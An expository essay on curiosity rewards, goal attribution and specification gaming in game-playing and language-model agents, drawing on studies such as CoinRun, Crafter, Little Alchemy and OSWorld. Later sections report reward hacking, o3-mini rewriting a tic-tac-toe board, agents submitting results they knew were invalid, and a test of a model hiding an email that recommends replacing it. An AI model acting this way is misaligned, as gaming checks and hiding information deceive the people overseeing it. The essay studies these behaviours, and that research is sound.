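An *extrinsic reward*, such as points in a game, comes from the task. An *intrinsic reward* is computed by the agent itself, for example from how surprising an event was. An agent that plays without a score therefore still has a reward, which a programmer chose hoping it would lead to exploration.

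### Curiosity as prediction error

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for making wrong predictions. After each action, a network predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's reward is the size of the error:

curiosity reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current screen, aₜ is the action, φ(xₜ₊₁) is a list of numbers summarizing the next screen, and f is the prediction of that list. The reward is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual numbers.

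Suppose that in Breakout the summary contained only the ball's horizontal and vertical position. (The real summaries had 512 numbers with no such simple meaning.) The rewards might look like this:

| Event | Predicted position | Actual position | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball crosses empty space | 40, 60 | 41, 60 | 1² + 0² = 1 |
| The ball bounces around in a half-broken wall | 40, 60 | 44, 57 | 4² + 3² = 25 |

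The prediction network keeps learning from what happens, so a bounce that earns 25 the first time earns less as it becomes familiar. To keep collecting reward, the agent has to find events it can't yet predict.

Agents did badly when they tried to predict every pixel, probably because small, irrelevant details made up most of the error. They did better when they predicted a summary of the screen produced by either a network with fixed random settings or a network that had learned to tell which action led from one screen to the next. The second kind of summary favors the things an agent controls.

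### Progress without points

Burda and colleagues tested curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. In the main experiments, the agents never received the scores, which the researchers used only for evaluation.

They also hid the end of each game from the agents. An agent that earns some reward at every step will learn to survive if its training data shows that the rewards stop when the game ends. In some games, an agent needs to do little more than survive to score well. In Breakout, for example, a reward of one point for every step alive is enough to produce high scores.

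Even so, agents using the learned summary beat random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using the random summary did so in 70%. In some games they scored about as well as agents trained on the game's score. In Super Mario Bros., the agent with the most computing power discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Random play is a low standard, though, and the curious agents failed to beat it in at least a quarter of the Atari games. In some, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they did worse than random play, either because exploring didn't lead to points or because they explored poorly.

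In Pong, the agent's games kept getting longer after its score had stopped rising. Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising bounces of the ball rather than points. Someone who saw only the rising scores early in training might have thought the agent was trying to win. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the software running the game.

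### Avoiding death and watching television

The curious agents learned to avoid dying even though nothing punished them for it. Death sends an agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, every hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, but losing the last life restores the complete wall. An agent that keeps the ball in play therefore makes more prediction errors, and it scores points as a by-product.

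This apparent wish to survive depends on where the game puts a player who dies. If each death led to a new, randomly generated level, the same reward could encourage the agent to die.

Burda and colleagues also showed how the reward can mislead an agent. They built a maze of nine rooms and, this time, rewarded the agent for reaching a goal in the room farthest from the start. An agent with only that reward never found the goal, while an agent that was also curious usually learned to reach it every time.

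The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents could never learn to predict the next picture, so each change of channel kept producing a large error and a large reward. They took far longer to learn to reach the goal, though some eventually reached it consistently.

Human curiosity seems to work differently. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes evidence that people are motivated more by how quickly their uncertainty falls than by the uncertainty itself. Suppose the agent's average error at the television starts at 25 and is still 25 after a thousand channel changes. A reward for error would give the agent 25 each time, but a reward for improvement would give it nothing. Both rules would reward the agent for exploring an unfamiliar room where its error falls from 25 to 1, until it had learned the room.

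Programmers can reward improvement too, so an agent that ignored the television would not necessarily be curious in the way people are. Human curiosity may not even follow a single rule that we could compare the agent with. According to *A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017), people are most curious about things they half know when how often they encounter something depends on how likely they are to need it. When the two are unrelated, people are most curious about things that are new to them.

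### Why novelty leads to progress in games

Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well because of how people design games. Like architects and urban planners, game designers guide people through a space, arranging it so that players keep meeting new things as they advance. In a game like Super Mario Bros., the start soon becomes familiar, and most of the new scenery and enemies lie toward the exit. An agent that heads for whatever it can't predict will therefore tend to move toward the exit, whether or not it has learned that there is one.

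If this is right, progress without a score is weak evidence of human-like curiosity. A program that seeks out its own prediction errors will advance through such a game, just as a person who wants to see what comes next will. Much of the program's apparent purpose comes from the game, in the way that the winding path of Simon's ant comes largely from the ground it crosses.

Disguising the objects did not slow the curiosity-driven agent of Dubey and colleagues, so the designer's pictures seem to affect these agents less than the layout does.

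Burda and colleagues offered this explanation for their results but did not test it, and one of their experiments suggests that it is incomplete. A simulated four-legged robot with eight movable joints developed something like walking from curiosity alone, on a track that was not a game designed for human players. However, engineers gave the robot a body suited to walking, which is also a kind of help.

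### The missing control

A direct test would run the same curious agents in two sets of environments, one designed for people and one not, that were otherwise as similar as possible. No study appears to have done this. *Curiosity in exploring chemical space* (2020) used a curiosity reward to search for molecules in chemical space, which nobody designed for people to explore. But it combined that reward with one for the task itself, so it can't show what curiosity would achieve alone.

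The closest evidence comes from *SMiRL*, in which Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained two kinds of novelty-seeking agent, including the kind Burda and colleagues used, in settings that change whatever the player does. In Tetris, the agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse as training went on. They also got worse at avoiding fireballs in the shooting game Doom. A simulated humanoid robot learned to jump off a cliff and to roll around on a treadmill, which made it fall in many different ways.

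The researchers also trained agents with roughly the opposite reward, which was higher for situations that had been common so far in the same game:

familiarity reward = log p(s)

Here p(s) is the agent's estimate of how likely situation s is, based on what it has seen in that game. These agents learned to play Tetris without losing, to dodge fireballs and to keep the robot from falling. An agent that has been playing well rarely sees full boards or explosions, so avoiding unusual situations kept it playing well.

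Berseth and colleagues attribute the difference to how each environment produces novelty. In many games, little changes until the player does something skilful, so an agent has to develop skills to see anything new. In Tetris, pieces keep falling, and random play fills the board with new, disordered arrangements. The researchers used entropy to compare the variety of situations that novelty-seeking and random agents reached. The novelty-seeking agent's entropy was 17.2 higher than the random agent's in the Atari game Berzerk but only 1.5 higher in Tetris, which was within the margin of error.

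But people designed Tetris and Doom for other people too, so the results can't show what curious agents do in environments that nobody designed for people. They do show that human design alone doesn't make novelty lead to success, and that Burda and colleagues' explanation applies only to games where a player needs skill to reach new things.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes two small worlds built to separate these cases. One is a maze where nothing moves except the agent. An agent that sought surprise found the goal, while an agent that avoided surprise stood still. In the other world, butterflies fly at random. The agent that avoided surprise caught them because each catch removed a source of change. The agent that sought surprise left them alone.

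Neither agent's reward included a term for exits or butterflies. Yet someone watching the maze would say that only the first agent had a goal, and someone watching the butterflies would say that only the second did.

Researchers can also hold the agent constant and change only the quality of the design. In *Evaluating Environments Using Exploratory Agents*, Khaleque, Cook and Gow (2024) ran one exploring agent on five generated levels meant to be engaging, with varied objects and slopes, and on five emptier ones. Measures of its exploration clearly distinguished the two groups. But the researchers had programmed the agent to head for large objects, clusters of objects and high ground, so it behaved differently where there were more of them. The experiment shows that a level's design affects how exploratory an agent looks, but it doesn't show whether the agent's motives resemble a person's.

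Rearranging a single game would be a cleaner test. A programmer could keep every screen of a Mario level but move the unfamiliar ones into side passages that lead away from the exit. If people still finished the level and curious agents no longer did, the original layout of the screens would explain much of the agents' success.

### Overlap with human play

Another approach is to compare what agents and people see while they play. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) analysed recordings of 26 combinations of agent and environment. Seven agents each played Breakout, the submarine game Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and five played a wood-collecting task in Minecraft. Some had trained for points, some for novelty and some for both, while one acted at random and one did nothing.

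The researchers calculated three quantities from each recording that programmers also use as intrinsic rewards:

- *Input entropy* is high when a player sees many different screens about equally often.
- *Information gain* is how much a player's experience reveals about what follows from each action.
- *Empowerment* is how far the player's choice of action determines what happens next.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) illustrates empowerment with slippery ice. If four keys reliably move a figure to four different places on firm ground, the player can choose among four outcomes, which is 2 bits of empowerment. If the figure slides on ice in a random direction whichever key the player presses, empowerment is zero. The outcome on ice is harder to predict, so a reward for prediction error draws an agent to the ice, while a reward for empowerment draws it to firm ground.

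To compare agents with people, Matusch and colleagues shrank every screen to an 8-by-8 grid with four levels of brightness, so that nearly identical screens counted as the same. They then calculated:

overlap = number of screens that both players saw ÷ number of screens that either player saw

The table shows how strongly each quantity correlated with this overlap and with the game's own reward across all 26 recordings.

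| Quantity | Correlation with overlap | Correlation with game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Game reward | 0.67 | – |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards may be more useful than game rewards for building agents that behave like people. But they measure similarity by comparing the screens that agents and people saw, and two players can see the same screens for different reasons. The measure also ignores which actions the players took and the order in which they saw the screens.

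An agent can also raise its overlap by seeing more screens. Suppose a person saw 100 different screens. An agent that saw 10 of these and no others has an overlap of 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. If another agent saw 400 screens, including 60 of the person's, it and the person saw 440 different screens between them, so its overlap is 60 ÷ 440, or about 14%. The second agent counts as more human-like even though the person never saw 340 of its screens. Seeing more screens usually raises input entropy too, so the two measures would tend to rise together whatever the players' motives.

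The overlaps between agents and people were small, with a high of 3.5% in Breakout. In Seaquest the best agent reached 0.37% and the random agent 0.31%. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent trained only for novelty overlapped less with people than the random agent did. The figures are low partly because the agents played much more than the people. Each Atari recording of an agent had 100 million frames, while the human recordings had about 250,000 per game.

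Including the agent that did nothing strengthens the correlations, because it ranked at or near the bottom on every measure. Readers can use the published values for each game to recalculate the correlation between input entropy and overlap without this agent.

| Game | All seven agents | Without the agent that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | 0.05 |

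Among the remaining six agents in Montezuma's Revenge, overlap is almost unrelated to entropy but correlates with game reward at 0.96. Most of that correlation comes from one agent, which trained for both points and novelty and had the highest overlap and reward. Correlations across six agents are unreliable, but these suggest that much of the original relationship came from the difference between playing and not playing.

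The overall result does not depend entirely on the choice of overlap measure, since the correlation for input entropy was 0.77 with a second measure of similarity. But Matusch and colleagues didn't know what instructions the human players had received. If the players had been told to aim for a high score, their play would be a poor guide to human curiosity.

### People and agents in Crafter

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in November 2026, avoids this problem by giving people no goal. Its 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The participants watched a video about the controls that mentioned no aim or score, then played for up to 20 minutes. None had seen Crafter before, though 77% of the children and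 54% of the adults had played Minecraft.

The researchers measured how much of the map each player visited and how many achievements they reached, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. Players could not see the list of achievements. The researchers also trained three types of agент for a million steps each. One type received rewards based on entropy, another based on information gain, and the third for the achievements themselves.

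Adults explored further than both types of curious agent on every measure. The agents rewarded for information gain did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map.

In adults, entropy, information gain and empowerment all rose with the number of achievements. In children, only entropy and empowerment did. The researchers suggest that children try many actions that have no effect, which adds to their information gain without leading to achievements. The preprint had reported a consistent link only for entropy and empowerment.

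These correlations don't show that people were seeking entropy or empowerment, because progress in the game almost automatically increases both. The researchers counted a player's possessions as part of the situation, so anyone who makes more tools passes through more situations and has higher entropy. They defined total empowerment as the sum of the player's control in every situation, and treated untried actions as giving little control. A player who made tools only to impress a friend would therefore score higher on both measures.

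The agents provide a way to check whether these measures reveal motives, because the researchers knew what rewarded each agent. The agents trained for achievements did as well on entropy and empowerment as the agents trained for information gain, although neither quantity was part of their reward. The agents trained for entropy had lower entropy than the other trained agents. Their reward responded to small differences in their input that the researchers' measure ignored. If these measures don't identify what the agents were rewarded for, they can't identify people's motives either.

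The study did not include an agent trained for empowerment, because calculating empowerment at this scale takes too much computation. It therefore doesn't show whether such an agent would explore more like a person.

The players' spoken remarks suggest another difference. Ten children talked to themselves enough for the researchers to analyse. Those who spoke more often of goals, with remarks such as "I need meat!", reached more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.80. The sample is tiny, and children who were doing well may have had more goals to talk about. But if setting goals does help people explore, agents rewarded only for novelty lack part of what people do.

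### A motive that disappears with the meaning

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence that people seek empowerment. It analyses data from 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2 online with no payment or other outside reward. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to create up to 720 elements. Only about 1.3% of the possible combinations work. Some elements are far more useful than others. For example, "human" leads to 83 further elements and "alien" to only one.

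Players preferred combinations likely to produce useful elements, even after the researchers accounted for how likely each combination was to work. They were also more likely to keep playing if they had recently made something useful.

The researchers then made two versions of a similar game with the same recipes, one with normal names and pictures for the elements and one with invented names and scrambled pictures. The 97 people who played the first version found an average of 89 elements, while the 98 who played the second found an average of 28 and showed no preference for useful elements. These participants received a reward for finding new elements, so their motives weren't purely intrinsic.

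People may have wanted useful elements just as much in the scrambled version but could not tell which ones were useful. Familiar meaning therefore affects both how well people play and which motives an observer can detect.

Brändle and colleagues consider the objection that one designer invented all the recipes. They reply that players share the designer's intuitions, and that games have to feel natural to people anyway. That is a good reason to use the game to study people, but a language model could have absorbed the same intuitions from human text and could choose useful elements without any drive toward empowerment.

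In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had four language models play Little Alchemy 2. The table shows the average number of elements each model found in 500 attempts.

| Player | Elements found |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

Three of the models mostly favored elements they had rarely used and gave almost no weight to empowerment. The exception, o1, gave empowerment more weight than people did. Pan and colleagues call this a human-like strategy.

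A simpler explanation of the result is that o1 may have learned some of the game's recipes from guides, since people had downloaded the game over ten million times by 2021. If it learned that "human" leads to many other elements, it would use "human" often, and the analysis would count this as a preference for empowerment. Players were also told to discover new elements, so a model could do well just by following instructions.

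Pan and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 70B to see why it neglected empowerment. The features that best predicted the model's choices were in its first layer, and information about how often it had used an element was strongest in the second. Information about empowerment did not peak until layer 72. The researchers conclude that the model decides too early, before taking empowerment into account.

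A follow-up experiment in the same paper complicates this account. When the researchers disabled the feature most closely related to empowerment, empowerment carried even less weight in the model's choices, so the late layers must still have had some influence on what the model chose.

All four models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. A version of the game with invented names and newly made recipes would be a better test, because a model could not recall which elements are useful. People lost their preference for useful elements when the names meant nothing. If a model developed that preference while learning the new recipes, it would have discovered which elements lead to more new ones, though it might still be using them only because the task was to find as many elements as possible.

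## What success reveals about an agent's goals

People can play a game for hours without caring much about the score. In *The Motivational Pull of Video Games*, Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski (2006) tested an explanation from self-determination theory, which holds that people enjoy activities that satisfy certain psychological needs. Two of these needs are autonomy, the sense of acting by choice, and competence, the sense of being good at something. Players who felt more autonomy and competence in a game tended to enjoy it more. A third need, for connection with other people, also helped predict enjoyment and future play in the paper's last study, which surveyed an online community of people who had played multiplayer games.

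*The motivational pull of video game feedback, rules, and social interaction* (Rogers, 2015) provides more direct evidence of cause, from an experiment in which people played a game that emphasized either feedback, rules or social elements. Flexible rules made players feel competent, social elements made them feel connected to others, and both feelings led to enjoyment.

A game designer can't program the feelings that players enjoy, but can add points that show players they are improving. Points partly stand in for those feelings, and an agent trained on the score gets only the points.

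### When the score and the point of the game differ

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that behaved in ways their developers did not expect. One concerns CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

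Similarly, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points, although the goal of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon.

Rewarding success itself does not always solve the problem. In another NetHack task, an agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, and one agent apparently succeeded 40% of the time. It had learned to stay on the first level and eat a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. These make monsters keep changing their appearance, and when one beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success.

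In early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents improved their results by learning to leave the area where their commands applied. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought for them.

Researchers understood these agents once they watched them play, because they already knew what each agent had been rewarded for. Working out an agent's goal from its behavior alone is much harder.

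### Why behavior fits more than one goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward from behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified a basic difficulty with this, that the same behavior can be optimal under many different rewards.

Two rooms, side by side, are enough to show this. Suppose that an agent can press a left key or a right key, and that pressing right in the right-hand room leaves it where it is. The agent always presses right. At least three rewards fit:

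| Possible reward | What the agent would be pursuing |
|---|---|
| 1 point for each step that ends in the right-hand room | Being in that room |
| 1 point for each press of the right key | Pressing that key |
| 0 points whatever happens | Nothing |

Always pressing right earns the most points possible under either of the first two rewards. Under the third, it is as good as any other behavior, because nothing earns points. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible explanation. Ng and Russell suggest preferring rewards that make the observed behavior clearly better than the alternatives. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it adds no evidence about the agent.

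An observer could get more evidence by swapping the rooms. An agent whose goal was to be in a particular room would then press left, while an agent whose goal was to press right would still press right. If an agent always acts in the best way for its goal, watching it in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity.

But real agents make mistakes, and so do people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what happens when an observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe behavior as the product of two unknowns:

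π = p(R)

Here π is the behavior, R is the reward, and p is the *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward into actions, whether well or badly. The agent that always presses right could be any of these:

- an agent that wants to be in the right-hand room and chooses well
- an agent that wants to be in the left-hand room and always chooses the worst action
- an agent that presses right whatever its reward

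Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward. Swapping the rooms therefore no longer shows which one an agent wants, since an agent that wants one room and always picks it will act exactly like an agent that wants the other and always picks wrongly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the odd explanations can't be rejected for being too complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few instructions, so the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original. They also argue that some empty explanations, such as an agent that has no goal and just produces the behavior, are simpler than any reasonable one. This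 second argument is less formal because program length depends on the programming language.

People can judge one another's goals, and they often agree about who is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they can't get from behavior alone. For example, an observer may assume that a player who keeps walking into spikes is clumsy and doesn't want to die. Such assumptions have a long record of working when applied to people, but not when applied to a new kind of agent.

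Researchers who train an agent know which reward they used, but that does not settle what the agent's goals are, because agents do not always learn to pursue the reward used in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing agents. The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only reward is a coin at the far right, beyond various obstacles. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a huge number of them and can't succeed by memorising a few.

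Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The CoastRunners agent scored well because the reward poorly matched what the researchers wanted. The CoinRun reward was exactly what the researchers wanted, but the agent scored badly once the coin had moved.

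An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The coin had always been beside the wall at the end of the level, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

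The agent also had a second part, called the critic, which estimated future reward during training. Its estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chose the actions, however, behaved as if the goal were to move right, so such an agent may not have a single goal.

Later work supports the idea that the coin hardly mattered to these agents. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that an agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

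The problem is also fairly easy to reduce in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when as few as 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. When researchers don't know which detail to vary, they can use a program to search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found this more reliable than choosing levels at random, though not perfect.

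These remedies work for the same reason as swapping the two rooms. Platform games usually put the exit on the right, and while every level followed this convention, going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. The agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin, which was the designer's goal.

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening them. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless.

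Langosco and colleagues compare agents that pursue a stand-in for their original target to humans. Evolution favored people who left more descendants, yet people care more about things like food and love, which used to go along with having descendants. Agents and people can both pursue stand-ins, but they differ in what those stand-ins are and what else depends on them.

### Language-model agents and the letter of the task

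A language-model agent usually receives its goal as an instruction, such as "win the game". Its training text contains many accounts of why people play, so it can describe its moves in terms of curiosity or determination whether or not it has anything like those motives.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why goals are harder to attribute to language models than to animals. Observers can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so if it goes to an unattended plate, they can infer that it believes the plate has food on it. With a language model, they are often unsure of both the goal and the belief, and one action can't reveal both. A game helps a little because observers can compare the model's statements with its actions.

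An agent that learns from people can still pursue different goals from theirs. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI first trained to imitate videos of people playing Minecraft and then rewarded for obtaining particular items. A glitch could make an item appear in the inventory without the agent making it. The agent learned to use the glitch, which earned the reward but left it without the table it needed to make better tools. A version trained only on the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably make tables and simple tools, did not have this problem.

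Some language models have met a game's winning condition without really playing the game. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models played tic-tac-toe in a setting where they could also change the state of the game. OpenAI's o3-mini proposed rewriting the board to give itself two marks in a row and then completing the line. Models in the study also changed the rules, for example so that a full board counted as a win for their side.

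These models may have been trying to follow instructions when they changed the board, rather than trying to win by any means. The published examples from o3-mini are labeled "creative" and "evil", after the kind of prompt the model received, and a model could read a request for creativity as permission to change the board. People also cheat at games, so cheating alone does not distinguish human motives from others.

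Misunderstanding can't explain every case, however. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the score without solving the problem. Judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, and the agents frequently submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. Prompts that drew attention to validity reduced the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents could evidently describe the intended goal but often did not pursue it.

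Agents may also find shortcuts that nobody planted. In *CausalGame* (2026), language-model agents had to discover the hidden causes at work in a game. Some agents seemed to know too much in their reports, and the researchers found that the software was leaking the name of the hidden scenario. Across 13 affected models, the final report repeated that name in between 20% of trials (Grok-4.20) and 62% (GLM-5.1). The researchers fixed the leak before collecting their main results.

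Researchers can learn more about what an agent is pursuing by changing what is at stake and keeping the rest of the task the same. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does this in some of its eight settings, none of which is a game. In one, a model sorts a user's emails into those to read and those to ignore. One email recommends replacing either the user's email assistant, which is the model itself, or the user's assistant for Slack, a messaging program. If the model hides the email more often when it recommends replacing the model itself, the model's own position in the task must be affecting its choice.

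Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues interpret such a difference as a sign that the model cares about being rated highly. It could also be interpreted as self-preservation, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two. Adding a version in which the user would keep the assistant but give it a low rating might distinguish them.

The study also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model in each pair exploited flaws in its task 32% to 170% more often. Part of this increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit anything.

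### Knowing what people enjoy

A language model can also predict which games people will like. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked people and models about 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of which nobody had proposed before. In one, the first player can win only with a diagonal line. Over 450 people took part, and about 20 answered each question about each game. Some estimated who would win, and others rated how fun the game would be from 0 to 100.

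When models answered immediately, their ratings of fun matched people's poorly. Models that reasoned first generally did better, but unevenly, and more advanced models' ratings were not always closer to people's.

The models' predictions of who would win grew closer to people's up to OpenAI's o3, then moved further away with GPT-5. The researchers could estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit to those results, GPT-5's predictions scored 0.82, o3's 0.71 and people's 0.62. A model that is better at analysing a game can therefore be a worse guide to how beginners see it.

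Collins and colleagues also had o3 classify some models' written reasoning. When judging how fun a game was, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it with other games in about 98% of cases but worked through a series of moves in only about 41%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were about 99% and 11%. The models nearly always mentioned challenge and depth of strategy, which people often discuss when they write about games. A model can produce sensible ratings by making such comparisons and considering these features, without enjoying anything.

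The people in the study hadn't played the games either, so their ratings were also predictions. But a person can base a prediction on memories of enjoying similar games, then check it by playing the game. A model can rely on what others have written, just as a film producer who hates horror films can still tell which ones will be popular. According to the instructions, the experiment was about how people think about games, so a model had good reason to answer as a person would.

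Letting a model play first and then asking whether it had fun would not solve the problem, because the model could answer by predicting what a person would say after playing.

### Goals as predictions

The best argument for attributing goals to agents is that it can help us predict what they will do. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces this approach to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. On this view, whether a system really has goals depends only on how well we can describe its behavior in terms of beliefs and desires.

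Langosco and colleagues quantified this in a small grid world by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was heading for some square on the grid, or it had no goal and responded to each position in a fixed way. When an agent reliably went to where the goal had been during training, they calculated a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal, even though it was the wrong one. When an agent had memorised one route and got stuck after starting elsewhere, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

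Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested predictions on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned two in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. There were 276 possible pairs, and some objects had a color or shape that no agent had seen in training.

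If an agent has consistent preferences, a single score for each object should predict its choices:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose an agent's scores for a cross, a ring and a diamond are 3, 2 and 1. It should choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time, and the ring over the diamond equally often. It should then choose the cross over the diamond 88% of the time, which an observer can predict without having seen the agent choose between those two.

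Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of those pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The training did not require this consistency, since the agents had learned to find only one object at a time.

The agents also still placed some value on features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked those features. Shape usually mattered more to them than color, but an agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes favored color. After learning to find a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Observers therefore can't assume they know which feature an agent has learned to value.

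The goals we attribute to a language-model agent predict only some of its behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped well when researchers changed its environment without making the task harder, but was also sensitive to goal-like cues that had nothing to do with the task.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that such tests measure how well a formal model fits a system rather than an objective property of it. This objection limits what "goal" means here, but the predictions are still useful. "It goes right" correctly predicted that the CoinRun agent would run through the wall, while "it wants the coin" did not predict that it would run past the coin. We can justify attributing the first goal to the agent in the same way as any other useful explanation.

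Human-like motivation requires more than a goal of this kind. A maze agent's preference for crosses predicts where it will go, but a person's goal is also connected to things such as enjoyment and the decision to keep playing. Research on why people play suggests a way to test for such connections. A tester could offer two versions of a game with the same goal and points, one of which gives players more freedom in how to reach the goal. People should tend to prefer that version and play it for longer, while an agent that cared only about the points would have no reason to.

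If a language model also preferred the freer version, it might simply have learned that people do. The same preference would be much stronger evidence in an agent trained without human text or recordings of human play, and with a reward that did not favor freedom of choice.

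## Agents on websites, desktops and long video games

Language-model agents also shop online, fill in forms and edit spreadsheets, on websites and in programs that people use every day. These tasks are closer to ordinary life than most of the games and puzzles described so far, but they are harder for researchers to control.

A *computer-use agent* is a language-model agent that operates a computer for someone. In the simplest setup, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a click or text to type, and the harness carries out that action and sends a new screenshot. Some harnesses also send the page's code, which lists buttons and links as text, including any that are hard to see. Many agents can also write programs or type commands into a terminal window.

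### Two ways to install an extension

One task in OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use, is to install an extension for the code editor VS Code from a file on the computer. A person would usually open the extensions panel, find the right item in a menu and pick the file. As Epoch AI points out, an agent can do the same with one line in the terminal:

```
code --install-extension /home/user/test.vsix
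```

OSWorld checks only the final state of the machine, so an agent can pass by clicking through the graphical interface or by typing a command. Panels, menus and file pickers exist to show a person what is possible, and an agent that types the command doesn't need them. The agent still depends on human design, because programmers created the command for other programmers and explained it in documentation that a language model has probably read.

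A pass is therefore evidence that the agent can install an extension, but it can't show that the agent can find its way around an unfamiliar screen, which is what many people imagine when they hear that an agent can use a computer.

### OSWorld and its human baseline

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* has 369 tasks in real programs. Testers often leave out eight of them because those tasks require Google Drive. When the test came out in 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%.

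The human baseline comes from college students, whose median time was two minutes per task. Some took 15 minutes or more, and Epoch AI suspects that many of them were learning an unfamiliar program, such as the image editor GIMP. People who already knew the programs would probably do better.

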